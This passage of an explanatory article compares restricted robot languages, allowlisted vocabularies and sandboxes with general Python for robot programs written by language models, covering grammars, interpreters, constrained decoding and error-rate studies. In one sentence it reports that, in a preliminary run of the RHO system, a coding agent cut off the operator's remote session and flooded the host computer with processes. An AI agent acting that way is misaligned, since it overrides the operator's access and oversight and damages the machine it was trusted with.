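# Restricted languages versus general Python for robot programs written by language models

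## What does it mean to restrict the programs a language model writes for a robot?

A large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, can control a robot by writing a short program that the robot's computer then runs. The system's designer decides what that program may contain. The designer can let the model use a small custom language with a fixed list of commands, ordinary Python with all its libraries, or one of several options in between. Designers who restrict the language usually want programs that they can check and confine, while those who allow more of Python want behaviour that nobody had to plan for in advance.

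Writing a program is only one way for a model to direct a robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a spectrum that starts with choosing from a menu. In SayCan, a system from 2022, the model scores descriptions of skills the robot has already been trained to perform. Each score is weighted by a learned estimate of whether the skill can succeed from the current state. The robot executes the skill with the highest weighted score, and the cycle repeats. A program makes such choices while it runs, following rules fixed in its text for when to branch and what to repeat. Engineers can store the program, read it, correct one line and run it again from a different starting state.

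### From instruction to motion

The harness, which is the software around the model, builds a prompt from the user's instruction and a description of the robot's primitives. A primitive is a ready-made robot function that a program may call, such as one that locates an object, moves the arm or closes the gripper. The description typically gives each primitive's name, arguments and return value. The model responds with a program, which an interpreter executes statement by statement. Each call to a primitive runs a much larger piece of robot software.

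*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an open framework for testing models that write robot code, illustrates that lower layer. In its system, a perception primitive can pass a camera image and a phrase to a segmentation model, which returns the outline of whatever the phrase names. For motion, the program calls a motion planner or an inverse kinematics solver, which calculates the joint angles that bring the gripper to a given position and orientation. These components can also check for collisions and for targets out of reach. The language model therefore specifies positions in space and leaves joint angles to the solver, and a single line of its program may run the robot's controller through many update cycles.

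The path is much the same on a mobile robot. *Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots* (2023) presents CodeBotler, which connects generated programs to ROS (Robot Operating System), the middleware through which most research robots expose their sensors and motion commands. When execution reaches `go_to("lobby")`, CodeBotler publishes the goal "lobby" to a server on the robot, and the server drives the robot there. Because the call contains only a function name and an argument, not instructions for the wheels, engineers with a different robot can keep the program and write their own server for `go_to`.

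After a run, the harness may return error messages and new images to the model, which then writes a corrected program. Engineers may instead use a frozen program, which is developed with the model's help and then run unchanged, with no further model calls.

### Code as Policies

Much of this arrangement goes back to *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which used OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model. The prompt contained hints, which were import statements naming the available functions, and examples, which paired an instruction written as a comment with the code that carries it out. A new instruction was added as another comment, and the model continued the text with code. A short filter checked that code, and then Python's built-in `exec` function ran it with the named functions in scope.

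The generated programs could contain feedback loops and arithmetic, which a menu of skills lacks. When told to move a red block to the right, 5 cm at a time, while it was to the left of a blue bowl, the model wrote a `while` loop that rechecked the block's position before each move. The prompt contained no example of such a loop. The programs used NumPy, a library for numerical arrays, and Shapely, a library for shapes, for geometry.

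Liang and colleagues compared these programs with a planner that wrote its steps in plain English, running 50 trials per task on a simulated tabletop. With instructions and attributes that were not in the prompt, the programs completed 80% of the multi-step tasks, compared with 64% for the planner. The programs completed 62% of spatial tasks, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line. The planner had no score on these tasks because its English steps could not specify precise coordinates.

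The model could also call functions that nobody had written yet. Liang and colleagues parsed each program into its abstract syntax tree, a data structure that records how the statements and expressions nest, and searched it for calls to undefined functions. The model then wrote each missing function from a second prompt specialised for that task, and they repeated the search inside each new function. For example, a request for all objects above a certain size could produce a function that filters objects by area, which needed another function to multiply the two sides of a bounding box. On 37 robotics-themed coding problems, the larger Codex model solved 95% this way and 81% when it wrote each solution in one piece.

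Every function made like this is still built from Python's own operations, the libraries in scope and the primitives that the engineers supplied, so it gives the program a new name to call without giving the robot a new ability. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that what the perception functions can describe and which control primitives exist both limit their programs. No vision-language model of the time could describe a trajectory as "bumpy", so the programs had no perception function to call for an instruction about bumpiness. They also wrote that they could not tell beforehand whether a generated program would be correct.

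### Language, vocabulary and execution environment

"Restricting" a robot program can refer to three separate measures, and a designer can take any of them without the other two.

Restricting the programs a language model writes means limiting the constructs they may contain, such as variables, loops, branches, function definitions and imports. The designer of a restricted language chooses the permitted constructs in advance, and a parser or interpreter enforces that choice. The language can be a domain-specific language (DSL), which is made for one kind of task and has only the constructs that task needs. Factory robots used DSLs long before language models existed. *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* (2025) gives the example of RAPID, the robot manufacturer ABB's proprietary language, whose syntax and execution rules are stricter than Python's. A restricted language can also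 be a cut-down version of Python. General Python means Python with all its constructs and with libraries beyond the robot's own primitives.

A restriction on the vocabulary determines which primitives a program may call. It is usually enforced with an allowlist, which names every permitted function, and any other call is refused. The level of the primitives matters as well as their number. In *Code as Policies*, one call to `put_first_on_second` picks up an object and sets it down on another. In the lower tiers of the *CaP-X* benchmark, a program has to work out the grasp itself, using `solve_ik` to get the joint angles and `sam3_text_prompt` to get the outline of an object. *CaP-X* uses Python in every tier, so comparing the tiers can show the effect of vocabulary but not of the choice of language.

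Restricting the execution environment limits which files, networks, devices and other resources a running program can reach. An environment restricted in this way is called a sandbox.

The literature often treats a language and its vocabulary as the same thing. Cohen, Liu and colleagues (2024) write in *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* that researchers typically obtain a formal language as a subset of a programming language, by defining a set of functions by hand. But a list of functions does not restrict loops, recursion or arithmetic. They also point out that a Python program can output motor torques directly, so anything that prevents a generated program from doing so must come from outside Python itself.

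Here is a message in a very tight language, made up for illustration:

```json
{"tool": "run_policy", "subgoal": "tidy up around the laptop"}
```

The format allows one call with one argument, and no loops, variables or conditions. Li and colleagues describe several systems that use calls of this type, including Harness VLA and Pigey. The call goes to a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. The argument is a subgoal in free English, so there is no fixed list of possible requests, and checking that the message parses reveals very little about where the arm will go. The format also does not limit which files or devices the software behind `run_policy` can reach.

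RoboEval, a benchmark for service robots, has a tight vocabulary and a loose language. According to *Robo-Instruct* (2024), it provides eight Python functions as primitives. One task is to fetch a marker from the classroom that has no whiteboard. The robot has to look into one classroom after another until it finds the right one, which takes a loop and a condition and no ninth primitive. Yet a Python program with eight robot functions can also contain these two lines, unless some other measure stops them:

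```python
import os
os.remove("map.yaml")
```

They call no robot primitive at all, and they delete the robot's map.

*HexaShell* (2026) places tight limits on the execution environment and few on the language. The model's Python runs in a separate worker process, where variables and functions persist from one piece of code to the next. The operating system blocks that process from the network and all but a few files, and a host process that controls the arms and cameras receives every robot call. An attempt to delete a map outside the worker's workspace would fail. A call that sends the gripper to a badly chosen point on the table would still reach the host, because the sandbox protects only the computer, and any check on the movement is left to the host. The survey by Li and colleagues also describes damage in a loose environment, all of it to the computer. In a preliminary run of RHO,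 a system in which coding agents develop robot programs, an agent cut off the operator's remote session and flooded the host computer with processes.

It also matters whether a restriction applies to the model while it develops a program or to the program it delivers. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) let the model use a command line, network access and a simulator account while it develops a robot skill. The finished skill must be written in a reduced Python, and a validator rejects any that isn't. It may call six primitives, at most 90 times per episode.

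### Designs from narrow to wide

The menu lets the model write the least. The next design, a command list, lets it write calls with arguments in a fixed order. ROS-LLM, another system in the survey by Li and colleagues, can turn a model's output into such a sequence. Designs like these tend to have small vocabularies. *SkillComposer* (2026), a system for programming a simulated robot in conversation, starts with five primitives, including `move_to_object` and `grasp_object`, and checks each generated program before execution.

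A list of actions written before the robot has looked at the table cannot depend on what the robot finds there, so some designers add branches and loops through a behaviour tree. This is a controller whose nodes report success, failure or still running, and whose inner nodes decide what runs next. Others create a new language. TypeFly, a system for drones, has the model write in MiniSpec, a compact notation that an interpreter can start executing before the rest of the plan has arrived. *An LLM-powered Natural-to-Robotic Language Translation Framework with Correctness Guarantees* (2025) defines a robot skill language with keywords such as Forward and Backward, and a compiler translates the model's text into Python. The robot's computer then runs Python, but the model can only write what the language's small grammar allows.

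A designer can restrict Python by removing constructs, as Bai and colleagues do, or by keeping most of them and limiting which functions a program can call. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) takes the second approach. Its prompt forbids imports and undefined names, and allows only functions from a list or functions that the model has built and registered itself. The model can still break a rule in a prompt, however, so the rule restricts programs only if a parser or interpreter rejects those that break it. At the least restrictive end, *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding agent a terminal on the robot's own computer, along with documentation and a few starter scripts.

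| Design | What the model may write | Vocabulary in the example | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice from a fixed menu | The next skill, one at a time | Ready-trained skills, described in words | SayCan |
| Straight-line command list | Calls in a fixed order | Actions and services of a ROS robot | ROS-LLM, when it produces sequences |
| Small language with branches and loops | Commands, conditions and repetition in a custom notation | Drone skills | MiniSpec in TypeFly |
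| Python subset | Python without imports, `while`, `try`, classes or lambdas | Six primitives | Bai and colleagues |
| Python over an allowlist | Python without imports | Listed primitives, and functions built from them | *A Few Words Go a Long Way* |
| Python with libraries | Python with NumPy and Shapely | Perception and control functions named in the prompt | Liang and colleagues |
| Coding agent with a terminal | Any program or shell command | The robot's native ROS 2 interface | Chu and colleagues |

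The table orders its rows by language alone, and a designer can run programs from most rows with or without a sandbox. The vocabulary of robot commands does not always widen from top to bottom. The subset used by Bai and colleagues includes `move_pose`, which sends the gripper to a chosen position and orientation. A program in full Python whose only robot command is `put_first_on_second` cannot control the arm this way, even if it loads other libraries. Expressiveness, the range of behaviours that programs can describe, therefore depends on both the language and the primitives.

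### A running example

Suppose that a robot arm stands beside a table and receives this instruction, invented for illustration: "put every bottle on the table into the crate, and do not move while a person is within one metre". It has five primitives. `find(kind, place)` returns a list of the objects of one kind that the cameras can see in one place. `pick(thing)` grasps and lifts an object and returns true if the gripper holds it. `place_in(container)` puts the held object into a container, `person_distance()` returns the distance in metres to the nearest person, and `wait(seconds)` holds the arm still. A model might plausibly write the following Python:

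```python
crate = find("crate", "floor")[0]

def wait_until_clear():
    while person_distance() < 1.0:
        wait(0.5)

for bottle in find("bottle", "table"):
    wait_until_clear()
    if pick(bottle):
        wait_until_clear()
        place_in(crate)
```

The program runs, and it probably does the job if nobody comes near. But it breaks the second half of the instruction, because `pick` may take several seconds and the program reads the distance only before the movement begins. If a person steps up to the table halfway through, the arm keeps moving. The fix has to be below the program, either in a primitive that stops by itself or in a run-time monitor, a component that inspects each call as the program runs and can refuse it or stop the robot. The program can also fail to handle "every bottle", which is harder to notice. `find` looks at the table once, so a bottle hidden behind another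 never enters the list, and after a failed grasp the program moves on to the next bottle.

Other designs would change different parts of this text. With a command list, the model would need the number of bottles before writing anything. Bai and colleagues' subset has no `while`, so the model would have to write the wait as a `for` loop with a maximum count and specify what the arm does if the loop reaches that maximum. If the engineers had left out `person_distance`, the model could not replace it in either of those languages, whereas a model with camera images and a vision library could try to write its own person detector.

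Four criteria serve to compare the designs. Task success is the simplest: how often all the bottles end up in the crate.

An engineer can check some properties of a program before the robot moves. A static check, which examines the program's text or structure without running it, could confirm that `wait_until_clear` is called before every `pick` and `place_in`, but not that the cameras will see the person.

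Confinement limits the damage a faulty or hostile program can do while it runs to files, networks, and anything within the robot arm's reach.

The last criterion is how hard the rules are to write. A specification states precisely what a program must or must not do. For the one-metre rule, it has to cover everything that can move the robot, which among the five primitives above means `pick` and `place_in`. An agent with a terminal can send commands to the motors in ways that no one has listed, so the rule has to apply closer to the motors.

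## How is a restricted robot language built?

A restricted robot language needs a grammar, a command table, a parser, and either an interpreter or a translator. The grammar defines which texts count as programs. The command table lists the primitives, with the type and range of each argument. The parser checks a text against the grammar and turns it into a tree. An interpreter executes the tree directly, or a translator converts it into code the robot's software can already run.

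### A toy language for the bottle task

Here is a complete grammar for a small language, invented for illustration, that a model could use to write the bottle program. Text in quotation marks appears in programs exactly as written, a vertical bar separates alternatives, and unquoted curly brackets enclose items that can appear zero or more times.

```
program   ::= statement { statement }
statement ::= loop | retry | call ";"
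loop      ::= "for" name "in" "find" "(" kind "," place ")" "max" count block
retry     ::= "try" count block "then" block
block     ::= "{" program "}"
call      ::= "pick" "(" name ")" | "place_in" "(" name ")" | "clear" "(" count ")"
kind      ::= "bottle" | "crate"
place     ::= "table" | "floor"
name      ::= "a" | "b" | ... | "z"
count     ::= "1" | "2" | ... | "60"
```

The bottle program in this language is:

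```
for c in find(crate, floor) max 1 {
  for b in find(bottle, table) max 12 {
    try 3 {
      clear(60);
      pick(b);
    } then {
      clear(60);
      place_in(c);
    }
  }
}
```

A `for` loop takes the objects that `find` returns, up to the number after `max`, and runs its block once for each. `try 3` runs its first block and starts it again if a call inside it fails, up to three attempts in all. After a success it runs the `then` block, and after three failures the program carries on without running it. `clear(60)` replaces the `while` loop of the Python version. The interpreter reads `person_distance` every half second, and the call succeeds once nobody is within a metre or fails after 60 seconds. A failure outside the first block of a `try` ends the program and leaves the arm stationary.

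The language has no arithmetic, no list indexing and no variables except the names in loops, so the program refers to the crate by looping over a list of at most one. If there is no crate, the loop body never runs and the robot silently does nothing, whereas `find("crate", "floor")[0]` in the Python version would stop with an error. Every loop has a cap, so an engineer can multiply the caps before the run to find that the arm will attempt at most 1 × 12 × 3 = 36 grasps, but a thirteenth bottle would stay on the table.

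The grammar alone accepts some nonsense. `pick(c)` has the right form, and it tells the arm to pick up the crate. The command table rules this out by giving each argument a type and a range:

| Word | Argument | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| `pick` | An object | A name from an enclosing loop over bottles |
| `place_in` | A container | A name from an enclosing loop over crates |
| `clear` | Seconds | 1 to 60 |
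| `max` | Length of the list | 1 to 20 |
| `try` | Attempts | 1 to 5 |

A restricted language can have as few as three commands. In *ASCII Art Turns LLMs into VLA Controllers*, Jiang, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave a robot arm `MOVE(x,y)`, `GRIP` and `UNREACHABLE`. `MOVE` takes whole numbers from 0 to 191 for x and from 0 to 107 for y, which identify a square in a grid over the table. `GRIP` takes `PICK` or `DROP`, and `UNREACHABLE` takes one of three reasons for giving up. Their physical table measured 144 by 81 cm, so each square was 7.5 mm wide and `MOVE` could not specify a position more precisely than that. A `MOVE` with both numbers in range could still drive the gripper into an obstacle, because the ranges don't account for objects on the table.

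Once the parser has built the tree, the interpreter needs one function for each construct. This one, in Python, would run `try`:

```python
def run_try(node, names):
    for attempt in range(node.count):
        if run_block(node.first, names):
            return run_block(node.then, names)
    return True
```

The last line reports success after the final failed attempt, so the robot leaves the bottle where it is and goes on to the next. With `return False` there, one bottle the gripper could not hold would end the whole program. The designer makes this choice once, and the model cannot change it from inside the language.

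A translator does the same work by writing out code instead of running it. For example, the compiler in *An LLM-powered Natural-to-Robotic Language Translation Framework with Correctness Guarantees* translates robot skill language into Python. Engineers can then keep their existing tools, but an error during the run refers to a line of generated Python, and somebody has to trace it back to the text the model wrote.

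### Three languages in use

MiniSpec, the language for drones mentioned earlier, looks like a compressed version of the toy language. Chen, Ling and colleagues (2023), in *TypeFly*, designed it to make a drone respond sooner. With GPT-4, in March 2024, they estimated that each token the model wrote added about 2,800 times as much delay as each token it read. (A token is the unit, often a word or part of one, in which a language model reads and writes.) They therefore put long explanations in the prompt and kept the programs short. Every skill has an abbreviation of at most two letters, since their tokenizer encoded any two-letter word as a single token. This MiniSpec program searches for an object:

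```
8{?iv($1)==True{->True}tc(45)}->False
```

The drone checks up to eight times whether the object is visible (`iv`). The program returns true if it is; otherwise the drone turns 45 degrees clockwise (`tc`). The program takes 18 tokens, compared with 41 for the Python equivalent. A MiniSpec loop must begin with a fixed number of repetitions, so a plan cannot loop forever. But a plan can contain the keyword `replan`, which prompts the model for a new plan, so the whole flight has an upper bound only if the harness also limits the number of replans.

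The interpreter has two threads. One receives the model's text and splits it into statements, and the other executes each statement as soon as it is complete. The interpreter can also evaluate a condition while the model is still writing the block that depends on it. On eleven tasks with a small drone in an office, this cut the response time by up to 62% compared with Python programs with the same logic that started only after the last token had arrived. MiniSpec without streaming saved at most 32%, so a large share of the gain came from streaming. These figures depend on the speed of GPT-4 at the time and are now mainly of historical interest. The trade-off remains, because a streaming interpreter moves the drone before the whole program has been parsed. Checking the whole program first would mean waiting for the model to finish writing it, and without that check, a syntax error in the last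 line is found only in mid-flight.

Behaviour trees give the designer a grammar and an interpreter ready-made. BehaviorTree.CPP, a library widely used with ROS 2, reads trees written in XML and supplies the inner nodes, such as Sequence, which runs its children in order until one fails, and Fallback, which tries them in order until one succeeds. The designer adds only the leaves. In that notation, the handling of a single bottle might look like this:

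```xml
<Sequence>
  <RetryUntilSuccessful num_attempts="3">
    <Sequence>
      <Clear seconds="60"/>
      <Pick object="{bottle}"/>
    </Sequence>
  </RetryUntilSuccessful>
  <Clear seconds="60"/>
  <PlaceIn container="{crate}"/>
</Sequence>
```

In *BTGenBot-2*, Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026) trained a small model with one billion parameters to write behavior trees from a task description and a list of the robot's actions. A parser checks each tree against a file of permitted primitives. If the tree is malformed or uses an unlisted action, the parser rejects it and the model writes another. During the run, if a leaf fails and no Fallback or retry inside the tree recovers from it, a second validator requests a replacement for only that branch. With no example in the prompt, the model succeeded on 84.61% of 52 simulated navigation and manipulation tasks without the validators and 90.38%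 with them.

A program in the toy language or MiniSpec is a sequence of steps, while a Playful script is a set of rules, in any order, that the software evaluates continuously while the robot runs. Each rule names an action and the condition under which it applies. When two actions need the same part of the robot, the one with the higher priority gets it. The toy program and the Python version of the one-metre rule cannot interrupt `pick`. In Playful, a top-priority rule that holds the arm still whenever a person is near could interrupt `pick` halfway through a grasp, provided that `pick` can stop there safely.

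Berenz, Kim and Schölkopf (2026), in *Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models*, asked a coding agent, Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6, to write two behaviours in Playful for the humanoid robot Pepper, one for greeting visitors and one for guarding a spot. The agent had to write both the script and the Python modules that implement its conditions and actions. It was given only a description of the language, a tutorial and documentation of the robot's interface, and both behaviours worked. But the agent had moved much of the logic into Python, where a reader of the script could not see it.

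An expert then wrote guidelines on good design in such a language. With these in the prompt, the agent put four times as many logical elements (such as conditions and priorities) in the script as in the Python. Without them, it put about the same number in each. The guarding behaviour also reused more code, taking 61% of its Python from the greeting behaviour, compared with 15% without the guidelines. The test covered only one robot and two simple behaviours, and the guidelines improved the structure of programs that already worked. Playful also does not restrict what the agent can write overall, since the modules under the script are general Python.

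### Getting a model to keep to the grammar

The easiest method is to describe the language in the prompt. *CommandSwarm* (2026), a system that writes behaviour trees for groups of robots, gives the model the complete list of permitted actions and conditions, a skeleton of the XML and the user's command. A reply fails if it contains an unsupported node, malformed XML or explanatory text. TypeFly's prompt also includes worked examples, and more than 92% of the prompt is the same for every task. Models sometimes break such rules. When Izzo and colleagues gave GPT-5, in its slower "Thinking" mode, a task description and a list of actions, 86.53% of its trees had valid XML and 92.30% used only the listed actions.

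The harness can therefore parse each program and return the errors to the model. This keeps malformed programs from reaching the robot, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will then write a valid one. When Izzo and colleagues also attached their validators to Claude Opus 4.1, the share of trees with valid XML rose from 82.69% to 90.38%, leaving five of the 52 invalid. With their own model, the share reached 100%, and one correction was nearly always enough.

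A third method uses a subset of Python, which the model can already write well. The designer picks the Python constructs that have a counterpart in the robot language, and a translator converts them one by one. The translator could convert `for b in find("bottle", "table")[:12]:` into the toy language's inner loop, but it would reject a `while` loop because the toy language has no equivalent. The model must still learn which parts of Python are missing.

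### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding acts earlier, while the model is writing. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token from that distribution. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes a method in which a parser follows the text so far and the software masks every token that would provably violate the grammar. *Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to robot commands.

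Suppose that a model has written the bottle program as far as the first `clear(60);`. It is now inside the first block of the `try`, where the grammar allows `for`, `try`, `pick`, `place_in`, `clear` or a closing bracket. The model has seen far more Python than toy language, and its probabilities, made up here, reflect that:

| Next word | Model's probability | Does the grammar allow it? | Probability after masking |
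|---|---|---|---|
| `while` | 0.40 | No | 0 |
| `pick` | 0.30 | Yes | 0.75 |
| `if` | 0.15 | No | 0 |
| `place_in` | 0.10 | Yes | 0.25 |
| `import` | 0.05 | No | 0 |

The software sets the three illegal words to zero. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.40, so it divides each by 0.40 and draws from the result. The model's favourite word has become impossible. (Real tokens are often fragments of words. If the model has written `pi`, the parser has to know that only a token continuing `pick` can follow.)

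One time in four, the program will now contain `place_in` at a point where the gripper is empty. The grammar permits this, so the mask does too. Constrained decoding guarantees that a program is syntactically valid, but not that its actions make sense. This guarantee applies only if the model finishes the program, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Decode-Time Grammars* that a mask does not ensure that generation will end.

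Masking also ignores how likely the model is to finish well after each permitted token. In the formula below, α stands for the constraint:

```
p(next token | text, α)  ∝  p(next token | text) × p(α | text, next token)
```

The second factor is the probability that the finished text will satisfy the constraint. Simple masking replaces this probability with 1 if any legal ending exists and 0 if none does. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) builds a robot planner on a method called Ctrl-G, which estimates the probability with a hidden Markov model, a simpler statistical model that stands in for the language model. The constraint is a finite automaton, a diagram of states and permitted transitions. For a text of n tokens, an automaton with D transitions and a Markov model with H states, the calculation takes on the order of n × D × H² steps. Meta-Ctrl separates the rules on spelling from the rules on actions.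 In a plan without loops, a rule on actions could require a `pick` before every `place_in`.

In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested masking by having three models write 100 configuration files in TOML, a simple format for settings, ten times each. They counted the files that matched the reference exactly. Masking with a complete TOML grammar raised the share of exact matches from 31.3% to 48.1% for a model with 2 billion parameters, and from 40.3% to 41.3% for one with 32 billion. A model with 80 billion stayed at 62.5%, since it made almost no syntax errors to begin with. Masking reduced the share of invalid files from the 32-billion model from 10.2% to 6.6%. Of the 102 invalid files this model wrote without masking, 66 had conflicting keys, which a TOML grammar cannot detect.

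The experiment also showed that a small change to a grammar can sharply reduce a model's success. When Biagiola and colleagues removed the optional space before an equals sign, the 80-billion-parameter model fell from 62.5% to 1.9%, mostly because it ran out of time. Forbidding comments made no difference. Models usually write `name = 1` with the space, and a mask that forbids it pushes them into text they would otherwise almost never produce. In TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking, the constraint software could not handle a call to a function defined further down. One model was about to call `isPalindrome`, which it had not yet written. The mask blocked the name, so the model completed `is` as `isNaN`, an existing function that does something else, and the program compiled but was wrong.

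Neither experiment used a robot language, but a model writing in a robot language without `while` has to give up a much stronger habit than writing a space. A designer can reduce the risk by accepting harmless variations in spelling and by describing the grammar in the prompt, so that the mask rarely has to block what the model would write. Biagiola and colleagues also trained two models further to satisfy the TypeScript constraint. This narrowed the gap between masked and ordinary decoding, but masking still never produced a larger share of programs that passed their tests.

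Names need separate treatment because the toy grammar allows any of 26 letters after `pick(`, although only `b` refers to a bottle. Zhang and colleagues update the grammar while the model writes, so that wherever a name is required, it accepts only names that exist at that point. In their tests on database queries, a small model restricted by an ordinary grammar named a nonexistent column in 90 out of 90 queries. The updated grammar prevents such errors, and the share of queries that returned the right result rose from 76% to 100%. Updating the grammar slowed generation by 10.6% to 17.8% compared with ordinary masking. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, track types as well as names, which would also exclude `pick(c)`. They mention robotics as a field that needs programs to be right the first time, but tested their method on a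 video game.

All of these methods need access to the model's probabilities at every step, so a designer must run the model locally or find a provider that accepts a grammar.

### What the language costs

Writing the code is often the smaller part of the work. All of TypeFly, including its web page and vision software, came to about 2,500 lines of Python. Documentation takes longer to get right, because the model's training data contains few or no programs in the new language. Playful already had a published description and a tutorial, but its coding agent still needed an expert's guidelines before it used the language as intended.

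Training a model on the language replaces some of that documentation with data. For BTGenBot-2, Izzo and colleagues started with 594 trees that people had written for real robots and had another model generate variations, producing 5,204 examples. Training took about 30 hours on two graphics cards. The training examples for their earlier model, BTGenBot, did not include the list of available actions, and it kept to the list in only 63.46% of the new tasks. BTGenBot-2 learned from examples that include the list, so engineers can give it a different list for a different robot.

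The work of maintaining a restricted language depends on how many places describe the same command. A new primitive for the toy language would need matching entries in the grammar and the command table, a function in the interpreter and a line in the prompt, all consistent with each other. Adding ready-made skills can also lead to worse plans. Chen and colleagues kept only four high-level skills because the model, when given too many, built incorrect plans from those alone.

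Missing constructs are the hardest drawback of a restricted language to predict. If the instruction for the bottles became "put the tallest one in first", a Python program could call `max(bottles, key=height)`, given a primitive that measures height. The toy language could not use that primitive, because it cannot compare numbers. Its designer could add the word `tallest` to `find`, but would have to make another addition when somebody asked for the heaviest. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap with the task "find something edible". MiniSpec could not express "edible", and the model wrote a plan to look for an apple, a cake, a sandwich and an orange in turn. They did not change the grammar, but added a skill, `probe`, that sends a question to the language model during the flight and returns a short answer.

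A designer who extends the grammar has to recheck the old grammar's guarantees. With comparisons and a `while` loop, the toy language could handle requests for the tallest bottle, the heaviest bottle and most others of that type, but the limit of 36 grasps would no longer follow from the program's text.

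## Do language models make fewer mistakes in a small language or in Python?

Language models could make fewer mistakes in either one, depending on which of two effects is larger. A small language gives a model fewer ways to go wrong, because it has no imports to omit or library functions to get wrong. But models are trained on a vast amount of public Python code, while a custom robot language may be new to the model when it appears in the prompt.

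A rough calculation shows how they trade off. Suppose that a program has n statements and that the model gets each one wrong with probability e, regardless of the others. Then:

```
P(no mistakes) = (1 − e)^n
```

In a made-up example, a model that gets 2% of Python statements wrong would write a 40-statement program without mistakes about 45% of the time. The same job might take only 10 statements in a small language, and even if unfamiliarity raised the error rate to 5%, about 60% of the programs would have no mistakes. But programs in small languages are usually shorter because each primitive does more, and engineers can offer the same primitives in Python. A 10-statement Python program with the 2% error rate would have no mistakes about 82% of the time. An experiment therefore has to give both languages the same primitives to isolate the effect of the language itself.

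Experiments also differ in what they count as a mistake. A well-formed program, which is one that a parser accepts, may still call a function that doesn't exist, or run to the end but put bottles in the wrong crate. Even within one experiment, a model can write a larger share of well-formed programs in one language but complete a larger share of tasks in the other.

### Python as a first draft

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search*, compared the two options using Karel, a language for a simulated robot on a grid. Karel has five actions, such as `move` and `pickMarker`, and five tests, such as `frontIsClear`. It has loops and conditions but no variables. Its spelling is unusual, because every bracket carries a letter. This loop moves the robot forward until it reaches a wall:

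```
WHILE c( frontIsClear c) w( move w)
```

The experiment tested the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo in three conditions. In the first, the model wrote Karel directly. In the second, it wrote Python using only what Karel can express, and the program was then automatically converted into Karel. The third, which Liu and colleagues recommend, also asked the model to write a Karel version of the Python program as a backup in case the conversion failed. The table shows the share of programs that ended up as executable Karel.

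| Task | Karel directly | Python, then converted | Python with a Karel backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 45.3% | 88.0% | 88.5% |
| Maze | 57.8% | 72.4% | 92.5% |
| FourCorners | 93.5% | 83.1% | 94.0% |
| TopOff | 94.5% | 90.9% | 96.4% |
| Harvester | 79.7% | 67.5% | 80.2% |
| CleanHouse | 76.3% | 62.5% | 84.6% |
| DoorKey | 75.8% | 90.1% | 94.5% |
| OneStroke | 85.7% | 85.4% | 95.3% |
| Seeder | 88.3% | 73.7% | 74.7% |
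| Snake | 30.5% | 87.5% | 99.0% |

The combined method came first on nine of the ten tasks, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the model's familiarity with Python. The results for direct Karel and Python alone only weakly support that explanation. Direct Karel beat Python alone on six tasks, though one of those leads was tiny. Python has the higher average (80% against 73%) mainly because direct Karel did badly on StairClimber, Maze and Snake. The combined method also had two chances to produce a valid program. If direct Karel and Python alone failed independently, both would fail only about 5% of the time. The combined method failed 10% of the time, so the second chance alone could explain its lead.

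The methods that produced more valid programs did not always produce better ones. Liu and colleagues also recorded the reward that the best valid program earned, where 1 means a complete solution. On Seeder, direct Karel produced more valid programs than Python, but its best programs averaged 0.66, compared with 0.93 for Python's. The model may plan better in a language it knows well, although direct Karel did slightly better on CleanHouse. On Snake, the combined method produced valid programs 99% of the time, but the best of them earned 0.09.

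GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old, so these rates may not apply to current models. The experiment also didn't test general Python, because every program had to be expressible in Karel. A Python program that used a variable counted as a failure, even if it would have solved the task.

### Languages with little training data

Stronger evidence that familiarity matters comes from outside robotics. *A framework for assessing the capabilities of code generation* (Delgado, Burgueño and Clarisó, 2026) compared Python with OCL and Alloy, two languages for stating rules that data must obey. A typical task is to write the rule that a company may have at most 50 employees. The study used 182 such rules and varied the model, the prompt and the number of attempts, which gave 98,397 tasks. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and Llama 3.1.

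Almost all of the Python was well-formed, and up to 80% of it was correct. The models had trouble producing well-formed OCL and Alloy, and the programs that parsed were wrong more often than the Python ones. DeepSeek Coder did better in Alloy than in OCL, but only 40% of its Alloy programs were well-formed, and fewer than 15% of those were correct. One round of repair, in which the model was given the error and tried again, raised the number of correct programs by 10 to 20%.

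Some of these errors have little to do with familiarity. Neither OCL nor Alloy has a built-in type for dates, so the models used date functions that don't exist. Python has such a type, and Delgado and colleagues acknowledge that rules about dates may have given it an unfair advantage. Python's lead narrowed on the tasks OCL was designed for, such as rules about sets.

The measurements are also rough. A language model judged whether each program was correct, and when Delgado and colleagues compared such judges with a human expert on 1,512 programs, precision and recall mostly fell between 0.7 and 0.85. The automatic check for well-formed Alloy agreed with the expert much less often. These errors are probably too small to reverse a gap as wide as the one between Python and Alloy. A more serious limitation for robotics is that OCL and Alloy are rare but not small languages. For example, the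 models often broke the strict type rules of Alloy's set operators. A language with a dozen robot commands has even less training data, but a model also has much less to learn in order to use it.

LIrAs, a language for tasks that people and robots carry out together, is closer to the case in question. Each participant has a numbered list of steps, as in this example, made up for illustration:

```
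Human :
  1: moveTo door
  2: moveTo table
Robot :
  1: moveTo shelf
  2: moveTo table
```

The numbers synchronise the two lists. Both participants start step 1 together, and neither starts step 2 until both have finished step 1. The robot therefore waits at the shelf until the person has reached the door.

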